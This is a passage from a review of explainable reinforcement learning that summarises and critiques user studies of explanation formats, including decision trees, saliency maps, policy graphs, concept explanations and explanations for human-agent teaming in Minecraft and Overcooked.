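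- The second always moves up. The complete explanation is a single instruction, while the contrastive one has to separate the squares where Alice would also move up from those where she wouldn't.

Narayanan and colleagues picked policies that gave every combination of small and large trees. A small tree had three levels and four or five endpoints, and a large one had five levels and nine or ten. The 51 people in the analysis answered one question for each combination with each type of tree. The researchers told them to put accuracy before speed and used response time as the main measure.

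| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Response time | Rated difficulty | Correct, complete | Correct, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No clear difference (p = 0.052) | Complete easier (p = 0.002) | 86% | 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete faster (p = 0.004) | Complete easier (p = 0.011) | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete faster (p < 0.001) | No clear difference (p = 0.110) | 90% | 80% |
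| Large | Small | No clear difference (p = 0.683) | No clear difference (p = 0.233) | 84% | 92% |

(For two large trees, the main text of the paper gives p = 0.007, but the test statistic fits the much smaller value in its appendix.)

The complete tree did better than the contrastive tree on at least one measure whenever it was no larger. When it was about twice as large, the two did about equally well. More participants answered correctly with the contrastive tree in that condition, but the difference was about four people and was not significant.

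Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind takes effort. Their appendix lists a test of the "contrast reference impact", with p = 0.60. Judging by its name, this test seems to have compared questions that required Alice's rule with questions that didn't. If so, the result doesn't support their suggestion. People may instead have been slower because they had to check whether the rule applied.

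The trees stayed on the screen, so the experiment measured how easily people could look up answers without having to remember the second player's policy. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who can read a decision tree comfortably. They expect contrastive explanations to do better when the complete tree is too large to read. This seems likely for real agents, since even the tree for the pendulum task described earlier had more than 200 lines.

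### Saliency maps, reward bars and both together

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of explanation, shown separately and together. The 124 participants, recruited at Oregon State University, had not studied computer science or taken a course in AI. They watched an agent control a tank in a simple war game and, before each of 14 decisions, predicted which object it would attack. They then saw what it did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both, or no explanation.

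A saliency map highlights the parts of the game that most affect the agent's calculations. To make one, the program changes an object, for example by altering its health by 30 percent, and measures how much a predicted reward changes. Reward bars split an action value by type of reward. For the delivery robot, the value of −11 for leaving at once would become a bar of +3 for parcels delivered and a bar of −14 for flat batteries. Neither is a full causal explanation, because people have to work out for themselves how the highlighted parts of the game lead to the gains and losses the agent predicts.

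After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers gave 25 points for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies in preference to friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for minor insights and deducted a few for mistakes.

Only the group given both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group given none (p = 0.005). The published analysis of variance implies a lead of about 23 points, or nearly one idea. Anderson and colleagues report no direct test of both explanations against reward bars alone, so it is unclear which helps more, as with the two causal versions in the StarCraft experiment.

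Comparing all participants who had reward bars with all who didn't gave p = 0.012, and the same comparison for saliency maps gave p = 0.086. If each kind of explanation gave a modest benefit, the two benefits could add up to a detectable difference without the combination having any special effect of its own.

People learned different things from reward bars and saliency maps. Eight people noticed that the agent overestimated the penalties it would get for harming its own side. It had trained while making random moves, some of which hit friendly units, so it still predicted penalties for mistakes it no longer made. All eight had reward bars. About half of all participants did, so luck alone would produce this result about once in 256 times. The evidence for saliency maps is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, ten had the maps,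 and luck alone would produce at least ten about 15 percent of the time. The researchers also chose these examples from 18 categories of remark after seeing the answers.

The longer journal version, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, contains several signs that the combined explanation overloaded people:

- **Prediction:** at three of the 14 decisions, the combined group was the least accurate and the group without explanations was the most accurate.
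- **Time:** at every decision, the combined group took longer than the extra time for maps and the extra time for bars would together predict. The 2019 version adds that this group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.
- **Time pressure:** the combined group also felt more hurried than the sum of the two separate effects would predict (p = 0.015, apparently from a one-sided test).
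- **Mental demand:** people who had reward bars, with or without maps, rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who had only maps (p = 0.007).

At one of the three decisions, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's health, which objects were friends, and which enemies had the most health, and guessed wrong.

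Anderson and colleagues point out a flaw in their own comparison. The combined group could look at four rows of saliency maps, while the group with maps alone had only one. The overload may therefore have come from the number of maps, and a combined explanation with a single row might have been much easier to use.

Each of the four groups, including the one without explanations, was the most accurate at several of the 14 decisions. Reward bars seemed to help when the agent ignored an enemy tank that was threatening a friendly city. None of its six types of reward covered enemy tanks, so it preferred to attack forts. Most participants expected it to defend the city, and 77 percent were wrong at one such decision. In easier situations, at least three quarters of people predicted correctly without an explanation. The researchers recommend letting people request explanations when they need them.

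### Naming a danger instead of giving its value

The reward bars required people to interpret numbers. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, turn similar information into a sentence that names its source. While the agent trains, a separate model for each source of reward learns how strongly that source influences each action:

influence = |reward from this source| + discount factor × strongest influence at the next step

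The vertical bars remove the minus sign from a penalty, so nearby dangers, like nearby goals, have a large influence. When a user asks why the agent didn't go another way, the program simulates both routes and averages each influence along each route. It then puts the main difference into words, for example that going down leads through regions "influenced by dangerous blue obstacles" and that going up "feels safer".

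This explanation is fairly close to a causal one because it names something in the environment that made the other route worse. But it has no intermediate causes, and the influence models are separate from the policy. When combined, the influence models picked the agent's actual action only 72 to 76 percent of the time, though more often when an influence was strong.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the sentences on 81 people, who predicted whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a goal. In the first round, the researchers made the object on each person's chosen route dangerous, so everyone was wrong and had something to learn. The same object stayed dangerous in the next two rounds. After each round, one group read the named influences. A second group read the average action value of each route, such as 9.85 for up and 9.69 for down. A third saw a heat map with the value of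 every square, and a fourth saw only the correct answer.

| Group | Second prediction correct | Third prediction correct | Both correct | Comments calling the explanation useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named influences | 90% | 95% | 86% | 81% |
| Average action values | 81% | 81% | 67% | 48% |
| Heat map | 79% | 79% | 63% | 32% |
| No explanation | 75% | 70% | 55% | – |

The named influences were significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the values or the heat map. The gap of 19 percentage points between named influences and average values amounts to only four people, since each group had about 20.

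The sentences had an obvious advantage in this task because people could learn from them which object was dangerous, which was all they needed to know for the next round. The values 9.85 and 9.69 show which route the agent prefers but not why, so they are of little use in a new maze.

The heat map contained far more information than the sentence, but people rated it less understandable (3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4), less satisfying and less complete. All three differences were significant. The named influences also had the highest average rating for sufficient detail, although the researchers report no significant difference on that question. One participant found the named influences "a bit too brief" and asked what made the purple circles safer than the blue squares. To answer that, the explanation would have had to include the penalty for touching a blue square, which is the next link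 in the causal chain.

### Keeping conditions that may not matter

It is harder to name the cause of an event when the cause is uncertain. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) deals with teams of agents in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. If one robot puts out a fire while two others clear an obstacle, their records may not show whether the fire had to be put out before the obstacle could be cleared.

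To explain when a team does a task, the program simulates many runs and draws a diagram of each one, with arrows between tasks only where their order is known. The program marks another task as uncertain if no path connects it to the one being explained. It then looks for the shortest logical formula that separates the situations in which the team did the task from the others. The resulting text uses "must" for known conditions and "may" for uncertain ones. For example, two agents can do task C only after task A, and task B may also have to come first.

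These conditions resemble the preconditions in a causal explanation, but they come from the order of events. A task that always happens earlier doesn't necessarily make a later one possible.

For comparison, Boggess and colleagues adapted a method designed for a single agent. The adapted method explains each agent separately and merges the results, so its explanations have no uncertain conditions and can miss conditions that involve several agents. They can also include irrelevant conditions, which often makes them longer. In a rescue scenario with nine agents and seven tasks, the adapted method needed 54 conditions to answer one type of "when" question, and the new method needed 11, two of them uncertain. For questions about what happens next, the new method's explanations were sometimes longer. In a warehouse with 19 tasks, it listed 20 possible next steps (some tasks counted as both certain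 and uncertain), and the adapted method listed 10.

Twenty-one people used both methods to answer questions about a rescue team of four robots, with two questions of each type per method. The table shows the new method's lead in standard deviations.

| Question | Lead of the explanation with uncertain conditions | p |
|---|---|---|
| When do the agents do this task? | 2.16 | ≤ 0.01 |
| Why don't they do it in this situation? | 2.96 | ≤ 0.01 |
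| What do they do next? | 2.69 | ≤ 0.01 |

These effects are very large for an experiment with people, probably in large part because of the questions. One sample question offers "Maybe" as an answer, and another asks people to select every task that *could* come next. People can read the answer to the second question directly from an explanation that lists the possible tasks, but not from one that omits them.

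Even so, people could use the uncertain conditions. They took no longer to answer, and they rated the new explanations higher on all seven questions about quality, including the one about detail. Removing everything uncertain would have made the explanations simpler but also hidden what the robots might do.

### The same rules as a tree, text or program

All these comparisons changed what people were told. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) changed only how the information was presented. Each of 231 people received an explanation of the policy of a simulated car on a motorway in one of four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a modified text with simpler wording and indentation, or a program made of if-else statements. None of these is causal, because each gives the rules for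 what the car does without the reasons for them. The policy came from a collection of trees that people had specified, so it too was not learned through training.

Participants predicted the car's next moves in four short videos, then did so again with the explanation, rating their confidence each time. A correct answer earned between 0.2 and 1 point depending on confidence, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. The final score was the total with the explanation minus the total without it, so changing a fully confident wrong answer to a fully confident right one added 2 points.

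People with the tree scored about 2.5 points higher than people with the modified text, and people with the program scored about 1.4 points higher. When they could see the explanation, tree readers also got over one more prediction right, out of four, than readers of either text. One likely reason is that a tree reader follows only one branch, with at most three tests, while a text reader first has to find the relevant sentence.

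Yet people rated the modified text more useful than the tree or the program. They also found the program harder to use than any other format. As in the Ms. Pac-Man study, ratings did not predict performance well.

Experience with computer science changed both results. Trees and programs had a smaller advantage over the modified text for people with less experience. People with more experience saw less advantage in text over programs. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, and they judged it themselves, so the size of this effect is uncertain. One participant said that the program made them "second guess" their first choice.

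The researchers also showed half the participants an opening video of the car crashing, and the other half a video of it reaching the finish line. The same policy produced both. People who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude to the explained car, but their prediction scores did not differ significantly.

### Separating length, format and content

The five experiments differ in how well they separate the effects of an explanation's length, format and content.

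| Comparison | Content | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and contrastive trees | Same policy, but one tree relies on a memorized rule | Same | Varied separately |
| Saliency maps, reward bars or both | Different | Different | Different |
| Named influences, values or heat map | Different | Different | Different |
| With and without uncertain conditions | Different | Similar | Different |
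| Tree, texts or program | Same | Different | Different |

Narayanan and colleagues come closest to isolating length, since they compared two trees of each size for the same policy. But they had to use different policies to get the small and large trees, so if people are slower with a large tree, it may be because the policy itself is harder to follow.

Tambwekar and Gombolay can attribute their results to presentation because every version contained the same rules. But presentation includes the number of words, the layout and the reader's familiarity with the notation, and any of these could have caused the results.

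Where the compared explanations differed in several ways at once, changing one thing at a time would be more informative. Alabdulkarim and colleagues could add the name of the dangerous object to the sentence with the two action values. If people then predicted as well as they did with named influences, the benefit would have come from the name. Boggess and colleagues could delete only the "may" conditions from their own explanations, instead of switching to a different method that also adds irrelevant conditions. Causal chains could be tested the same way, by adding one intermediate cause at a time to the same sentence and asking a question whose answer depends on it.

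## Grouping states and variables into larger units

A program can shorten an explanation by removing causes from a chain. It can also combine many states, moments or variables into larger units and explain those instead. Researchers have built several programs that combine units this way but have tested only some of them on people.

### Many states in one node

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) summarise a whole policy as a graph. Each node is a set of states that the agent treats alike. Arrows between nodes show which action the agent takes and how likely it is to end up in each of the other nodes.

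The program first sorts states by the action the agent takes in them. It then splits a set whenever some yes-or-no feature makes a large difference to the states' value, which is the total reward the agent expects from there on:

importance = |average value with the feature − average value without it| × √(share with it × share without it)

Suppose the delivery robot's state has three such features: whether the battery covers the next trip, whether there is a parcel on board, and whether the corridor lights are on. That makes eight states. The robot charges in the four where the battery is too low. Say these are equally common and worth 9 with a parcel and 4 without one, whatever the lights are doing. The importance of the parcel is then 5 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 2.5, and that of the lights is 0. With a threshold of 1, the program splits the set by parcel and ignores the lights. The eight states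 become four nodes:

| Node | Action | States |
|---|---|---|
| Battery too low, parcel on board | Charge | 2 |
| Battery too low, no parcel | Charge | 2 |
| Battery sufficient, parcel on board | Deliver | 2 |
| Battery sufficient, no parcel | Wait | 2 |

Ten more irrelevant features would raise the number of states to 8,192, but there would still be four nodes.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing task, in which the agent must make one item from others. In an example with eight items, one node covers every state in which the agent has items 2 and 3, and the node's action is to make item 1. The other five items may be present or absent, so the node replaces 32 states. Items 2 and 3 are exactly the parts that item 1 requires, so a person reading the graph can check that the agent has learned the rule. Across tasks with between 32 and about a billion states, the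 number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items, while each extra item doubled the number of states.

These nodes have numbers instead of names. *A novel policy‑graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) presents CAPS, a later method that adds descriptions in words. CAPS records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and clusters similar states with a decision tree. Cutting the tree higher up gives fewer, broader nodes, so users can choose the level of abstraction. By default, the program picks the height that minimises the sum of the error in the nodes' values, the uncertainty about which action the agent takes in each node, and a penalty for every node. The default number of nodes therefore depends on how large a penalty the designer sets.

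People supply phrases such as "on the left slope", and the program labels each node with the phrases that are true in enough of its states. Saulières describes another method that starts from the phrases and puts all states that satisfy the same ones into one node.

A broad node can have a label that is true but excludes so little that a reader could not predict much from it. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, one CAPS label describes the cart as moving left or right and positioned on the left or in the middle.

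### What people did with the graphs

Liu and colleagues used the Mountain Car task to test the graphs on 163 people recruited online. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to back up the left slope of a valley to gain enough momentum to get out. The graph includes steps that a newcomer might not expect, such as the agent stopping acceleration when the car is high on the left slope and still moving slowly left.

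Each person saw one picture of the car and said which node matched the situation. They then learned the correct answer and predicted what the agent would do next.

| Graph | People | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's method | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| An older clustering method | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

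The paper's abstract gives 80 percent for CAPS and 10 percent for the next best method, but the results table gives 70 and 16 percent. CAPS has a large lead in both.

CAPS's lead doesn't show that it groups states better, because neither of the other graphs had descriptions in words. Matching a picture of a car to a numbered circle is close to guesswork. But missing labels can't fully explain the answers to the second question, since everyone had learned the correct node by then. People with Topin and Veloso's graph chose the right action only 28 percent of the time, slightly below the 33 percent expected from guessing among three actions. The size or layout of the graph may have confused them. A fairer test would use the same kind of labels on all three graphs.

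Liu and colleagues also showed people CAPS graphs of other sizes. They report that the automatically chosen size best balanced how well people understood the graph with how clearly each node indicated one action. Once people found the right node, they chose the right action about 90 percent of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the node.

In a second study, students explored a CAPS graph by asking "what if?" questions. Of the 44 who did this for Mountain Car, 21 became more confident that they understood the agent and eight became less confident. The abstract again gives a higher figure for those who became more confident, 68.2 percent. The study had no comparison group, so the graph may not have caused the change.

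### Leaving out what is always true

A policy graph groups states, but people often watch an agent one step at a time. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) explains each step with concepts. It defines a concept as a statement that comes from human knowledge of the task, relates to the task's goal and applies to many states. In chess, "king safety" is a concept, but "knight in A4" is not, because it has no stated connection to winning.

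This definition works poorly in Lunar Lander, where the agent fires engines many times a second to land a spacecraft. Twelve of the 13 prepared explanations include the same three statements: the action brings the lander closer to the centre, slows it down and reduces its tilt. Das and colleagues collected 323,507 examples from a skilled agent, and all three statements applied to all but the 809 from the final landing. Reducing speed is a real reason for the agent's actions, but users who read it at every step can't tell why the agent fires the left engine now and the right engine a moment later.

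Das and colleagues shorten these explanations in two ways:

- **Information filtering** keeps only the concepts that matter urgently. For example, the explanation mentions the lander's position only when it has drifted more than 0.15 units sideways, the point at which the agent starts to correct its course.
- **Temporal grouping** combines a repeated pattern into one explanation, such as that the agent will alternate its left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt.

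They tested both on 105 people in seven groups of 15. Everyone played three scored games, watched the agent play one game with their group's type of explanation, and played three more. The table shows how much their average reward per action changed.

| Explanation | Average change |
|---|---|
| None | −0.051 |
| Next action only | −0.049 |
| Action values | −0.067 |
| All concepts | −0.043 |
| Concepts, filtered | 0.034 |
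| Concepts, grouped over time | 0.100 |
| Concepts, filtered and grouped | 0.156 |

People who read the full list of concepts did no better than people who read nothing. The filtered and grouped version was significantly better than each of the first four conditions. Das and colleagues conclude that filtering and grouping are both crucial, but the evidence for this is weaker. With so few participants in each condition, a difference had to be about 0.2 to be significant. The combined version led grouping alone by only 0.06 and filtering alone by 0.12, so most of the improvement may have come from grouping.

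Temporal grouping also adds detail, because it shows what the agent will do over the next few steps. The explanation then uses more abstract units and includes more detail about later actions, and either change could have helped.

In the same researchers' experiment with Connect 4, a board game, the full explanations did help. The 75 participants had to learn where to place tokens to get four in a row. Scores rose by 0.215 with concept explanations and fell slightly without any. The explanations had little repetition to remove, because players make far fewer decisions in Connect 4 and a typical explanation contains only one or two concepts, such as blocking the opponent's win, that apply only to some moves.

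Both experiments measured how well people played, not whether they could predict the agent. Participants didn't know that the expert player was an agent. People in all groups tended to agree that their play had improved, including those whose scores had fallen.

### Counting units instead of following actions

In a strategy game, many units act at once, so grouping one agent's consecutive actions isn't enough. The number of enemy troops may fall because of a dozen simultaneous actions on both sides, so Zhang and colleagues don't attach causal links to actions, although action influence models do.

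MicroRTS, a small strategy game that researchers use for testing, represents its map of 16 by 16 squares with 27 features per square, or 6,912 numbers. The CausalXRL method replaces these with variables chosen by experts. Each variable counts the units of one type, such as the agent's workers or the enemy's barracks.

For every pair of counts, the program estimates how a change in one affects the next change in the other while the remaining counts stay the same. It does this for many game situations and draws an arrow if at least 97.5 percent of the estimates have the same sign. The arrows form two kinds of graph:

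- **The global graph** covers all recorded games. It shows which counts affect which, but not how strongly, or whether they raise or lower them.
- **The local graph** covers one situation and gives each arrow a positive or negative number for its effect.

In one situation, the local graph linked the agent's barracks to more ranged units, which shoot from a distance, and linked more ranged units to fewer enemy "heavies", which are strong close-range fighters. The agent then built a ranged unit that destroyed a heavy. Users can follow this plan without knowing which square each unit moved to. But the graph counts units without recording their positions, so it would look the same whether the ranged units were guarding the base or stuck in a corner.

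Zhang and colleagues showed the graphs to eight experienced strategy-game players, who predicted what would happen a few steps later. With the local graph, they got eight of eight answers right. Without it, they got four of eight right, although they could look back at earlier moments and see how much each feature had contributed to the agent's choice. Four experts seem to have succeeded only with the graph. If the graph made no difference, four such differences would all favor the same condition about one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory.

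The questions also favoured the graph. One asked which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more heavies, which is close to asking people to follow an arrow. That question tests whether people can read the graph, but not whether they could predict what the agent would do once they no longer had the graph in front of them.

On average, the experts rated the local graph 4.38 out of 5 and the global graph 3.75 for containing enough information. One expert wanted the global graph to show whether each effect was positive or negative. A loop in a local graph also looked like a contradiction to this expert until the experimenter explained it. In the loop, ranged units reduced the number of heavies on the agent's own side, and heavies reduced the number of ranged units. The two types compete for the same resources, so building more of one leaves less for the other.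 The graph had no variable for this competition, so it left out the cause a newcomer would need to understand the loop.

The threshold for drawing arrows also affects how detailed the graph is. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from the middle 95 percent of estimates to the middle 99 percent, both arrows of that loop disappeared from the global graph. Raising it from 90 to 95 percent removed the arrow from enemy barracks to enemy heavies, even though the game doesn't allow heavies to be produced without barracks. A stricter threshold gives a simpler graph with fewer doubtful arrows, but it can also remove real links.

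### One cause for a whole episode

CausalXRL still needs people to choose its variables. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, have a program find a single variable that accounts for how well an agent performs. It works as follows:

1. The program runs the trained agent many times and adds a small random amount to each action before the agent carries it out.
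2. It records all the states and actions in each run, along with the total reward.
3. It learns one formula that compresses the states and actions into a single number, the high-level cause, and another that compresses the random changes into a single change to that number.
4. It adjusts the formulas until the simple model responds to the changes in nearly the same way as the full system.

Suppose the delivery robot makes two steering corrections on its way to the dock. Raising the first by one unit adds 3 to the total reward, and raising the second by one unit adds 1. The program could then describe any pair of changes as

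high-level change = 3 × (first change) + 1 × (second change)

Raising the first correction by 1 or the second by 3 gives a high-level change of 3. These are different movements, but they count as the same in the summary because they have the same effect on the reward.

Interventional consistency is the match between the simple model and the full system. Testing for it is stricter than checking whether two things occur together, because the program changes the agent's actions and observes the result. Kekić and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, there is at most one perfectly consistent summary, apart from differences in scale and starting point. A perfect summary may not exist, and for real agents the program looks for an approximate one.

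The method revealed a flaw in an agent that swings a pendulum upright. The agent received more reward when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung counterclockwise. The task is symmetrical, so a good policy should do equally well on both sides. Comparing the average rewards for the two starting positions confirmed the difference.

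For a simulated robot that plays table tennis, the summary linked high rewards to swinging the arm back before the ball arrived and low rewards to swinging forward too early. It also indicated that balls bouncing close to the net or far out to the side were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls matched this pattern.

Developers could use such findings to decide what an agent should practise. The findings would be less useful to someone asking why the robot made a particular stroke, since they describe what makes whole runs go well or badly. The program produces heat maps, which the researchers had to turn into sentences themselves. The researchers did not test whether other people could do the same.

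### How closely a summary matches the agent

The usual check on a policy graph is fidelity, the share of the agent's actions that the graph predicts correctly. Liu and colleagues measured it over about 2,000 steps in each of five tasks. CAPS matched or beat both older methods in four of them. In the fifth, a small and very predictable grid, Topin and Veloso's method had the highest fidelity because it could almost memorise the action for each state, which defeats the purpose of grouping.

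Fidelity is an average, so it can hide rare exceptions. A graph that leaves out the delivery robot's dirty charging contacts, which affect one trip in a thousand, is still correct for about 99.9 percent of trips.

A graph can also predict the next action well and later ones badly. Suppose the node "battery too low, parcel on board" contains two equally common kinds of state, one where the robot needs one step of charging and one where it needs two. The graph gives a 50 percent chance that the robot will be ready after one step, although the answer is certain in every actual state. If the robot isn't ready, it certainly will be after the next step, but the graph again gives 50 percent because it doesn't record how long the robot has been charging. Topin and Veloso found that their graphs always predicted later actions correctly when actions had fixed outcomes. When outcomes involved chance,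 accuracy fell steadily as the graphs predicted further ahead.

Zhang and colleagues compared CausalXRL's predictions of the agent's action with those of two standard methods. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Environment | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel (two-player table tennis) | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
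| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

CausalXRL did best in the three environments with more variables. However, the test left out situations in which CausalXRL's graph contained no cause of the agent's action and so couldn't explain it. The models in this test also included the agent's action as a variable, while the graphs that the experts saw linked counts of units. A good score therefore doesn't establish that each arrow between those counts is correct.

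### Letting readers choose the length

All these methods fix the level of detail in advance, except CAPS, whose users can choose the size of the graph. Language models also make it easy to adjust the length of a text. In Kim, Chen and colleagues' *TalkToAgent* (2025), users ask about an agent in ordinary language. One language model picks a suitable explanation method, and another puts the result into words. The second model's instructions include a maximum number of tokens (pieces of words), which users can change, and a request to be brief because too much information may distract people.

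Kim and colleagues tried the system on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 matched 97.5 percent of test questions to the right method. The researchers judged the explanations' quality themselves and did not test whether users understood the agent better or which length worked best.

A token limit controls how much the model writes but not which facts it leaves out. A model told to halve its explanation of why a pump slowed down could drop the water levels, the effect on a neighbouring tank or the pump's next change of speed. *TalkToAgent* has a component that checks the code its models write, but none that checks whether a shortened explanation keeps the facts a user needs. Separate settings for numbers, intermediate causes and later actions would give users more control than a single length limit.

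## Experiments with people working beside an agent

Someone who works beside an agent has to read its explanations while doing their own job. Reading delays that job, so an explanation has to save more time than it takes to read. In the collaborative StarCraft scenario, people answered questions about clips, so they didn't face this problem.

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) compared a short and a long explanation, first with people who watched an agent work and then with people who worked beside it.

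### A phrase or a whole decision tree

Both experiments used Minecraft, a video game in which players collect materials, make tools and build things out of blocks. A person and an agent had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces. The agent could chop wood, mine stone and make tools and planks, but only the person could build. The agent left spare materials in a shared chest.

The agent followed two small decision trees. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and the other used this to choose the agent's next action. Each had four endpoints, with two tests on the way to each. The second tree changed as the house progressed, with five versions in all. Paleja and colleagues compared three displays:

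- **No explanation:** the game, with a window showing the agent's view.
- **Status phrase:** the same, plus a few words giving the tree's current output, such as the action the agent was taking.
- **Decision tree:** the same, plus the whole tree, with the active branch highlighted.

The status phrase is the text at the active endpoint of the tree. The tree also shows the conditions that led to this action and the actions that other conditions would lead to. It therefore contains everything in the status phrase, whereas in most comparisons in this field the longer explanation doesn't contain everything in the shorter one. Neither the phrase nor the tree is a full causal explanation, because neither connects the action to the goal of finishing the house.

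### Understanding the agent while watching

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display, in random order. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted them with multiple-choice questions about each of the three levels of situation awareness.

| Level | Example of a question | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | None |
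| Comprehension | Does the agent consider how much wood is in the chest when it makes a decision? | Phrase better than nothing (p < 0.05); tree better than nothing (p < 0.001) and better than the phrase (p < 0.05) |
| Projection | What will the agent do next if the person repeats their current action? | Tree better than nothing (p < 0.05) |

Paleja and colleagues report the tree's advantage over the phrase in comprehension only in the paper's supplement, which also lists the questions. Many of the questions are about which facts the agent uses or which actions its current strategy allows. The tree shows both, so people who saw it only had to remember them. People who had read only status phrases would have had to work out the answers from the agent's behaviour.

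Some projection questions were about what would have to be true for the agent to mine cobblestone, or what the person could do to make it chop wood. Gyevnar and Towers recommend similar questions, about what would have to change for an agent to act differently. A tree suits such questions because it includes the conditions for actions the agent isn't taking. The experiment shows that the tree helped people predict the agent, but not that it helped more than the phrase did, since Paleja and colleagues report no significant difference between the two in projection.

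### Building against the clock

In the second experiment, 30 people who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours built the house as quickly as possible. They first built it alone, then three times with the agent, once with each display, in random order. The researchers told participants they would be working with three different agents, although all three had the same policy. Half of the participants saw explanations only of how the agent chose its own actions, while the other half also saw what the agent inferred about the participants' actions.

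People's solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices and analysed the groups separately:

- Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation. They also finished faster with the phrase than with the tree, which brought no significant benefit.
- Experts finished more slowly with explanations than without them. This test combined the phrase and the tree, so it doesn't show whether the tree slowed them more.
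- Experts who also saw the agent's inferences about them were slower than experts who saw only how it chose its own actions. The extra information made no significant difference to novices.

The evidence for each of these results is fairly weak. The published test statistics imply a p-value of about 0.02 for the differences between the novices' three displays, and about 0.04 for each of the two results for experts. Correcting for just these three tests would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, so none of the results would meet it. The researchers also created the two groups after seeing the building times. With so few people in each group, moving one or two across the boundary could change the results.

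Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts lost more by paying attention to the explanations than they gained from understanding the agent. The researchers had used a pilot study with 30 people to tune the agent to be highly collaborative, so experts may have found its behaviour easy to predict without the explanations.

Ratings on a workload questionnaire didn't differ significantly between the displays, so they don't support this account. People may not notice the effort of glancing at a tree, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

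Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw the tree considered the agent more intelligent, felt closer to it, and rated it more highly as a teammate. The phrase did significantly better than no explanation only for closeness. People also trusted the agent more with the tree than without an explanation, but only in the half of the experiment that left out the agent's inferences about them. Paleja and colleagues report no rating on which the tree scored significantly higher than the phrase. A developer relying on these ratings would probably still choose the tree, although it did not measurably speed up either group.

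*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) similarly reports that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived the collaboration but not how well the team performed.

### How the same detail can help and then get in the way

A simple calculation shows how both Minecraft results could be true. Suppose someone loads parcels beside the delivery robot and loses 20 seconds whenever they misjudge where it is going. A newcomer does this on one trip in five, so they lose an average of 4 seconds per trip. An experienced colleague does it on one trip in 40 and loses an average of 0.5 seconds. A status phrase takes 1 second to read and prevents half of these mistakes. A decision tree takes 4 seconds and prevents all of them. The table shows how many seconds each person saves per trip:

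| Explanation | Newcomer | Experienced colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase, read on every trip | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 |
| Tree, read on every trip | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0.5 − 4 = −3.5 |
| Tree, studied before work | 4 | 0.5 |

The tree is the most useful explanation for both people if they can study it in advance. If they have to read it while they work, the newcomer does better with the phrase and the experienced colleague does better with no explanation. The phrase can't be studied in advance because it describes only what the robot is doing at that moment.

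These numbers are invented to match the pattern, and the Minecraft experiments don't establish that reading time caused the pattern. The first experiment measured answers to questions. In the second, Paleja and colleagues measured building time but did not test understanding, because interrupting people would have disrupted their work, so it is unknown whether the experts who slowed down understood the agent any better. A direct test would measure both understanding and speed in the same people using the same tree, with and without time to study it.

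The experiments have other limits. The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand, so it hadn't learned anything by reinforcement learning. Every tree had only four endpoints, and a trained agent's tree could be far larger and slower to read. The novices were slow builders who already knew the game, so the results may not apply to complete beginners.

### Studying the tree between rounds

If reading time were the only problem, people should do better when they can look at a decision tree before they start. Paleja, Chang and colleagues tested something close to this in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), with 50 people and agents trained by reinforcement learning. Participants played four rounds of the cooking game Overcooked in each of two kitchens. One group of ten saw the agent's decision tree after each round,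 while another ten played with the same agent without seeing its tree.

Seeing the tree did not measurably improve people's scores. This suggests that time to read isn't enough, but there are several other possible reasons:

- **The trees contained little to learn.** After the program had removed redundant branches, one tree had two endpoints and the other had three. People may have worked out the agent's habits by playing with it.
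- **The trees didn't fully determine the agent's actions.** Each endpoint gave probabilities for several actions, so someone who remembered the tree perfectly could still guess wrong.
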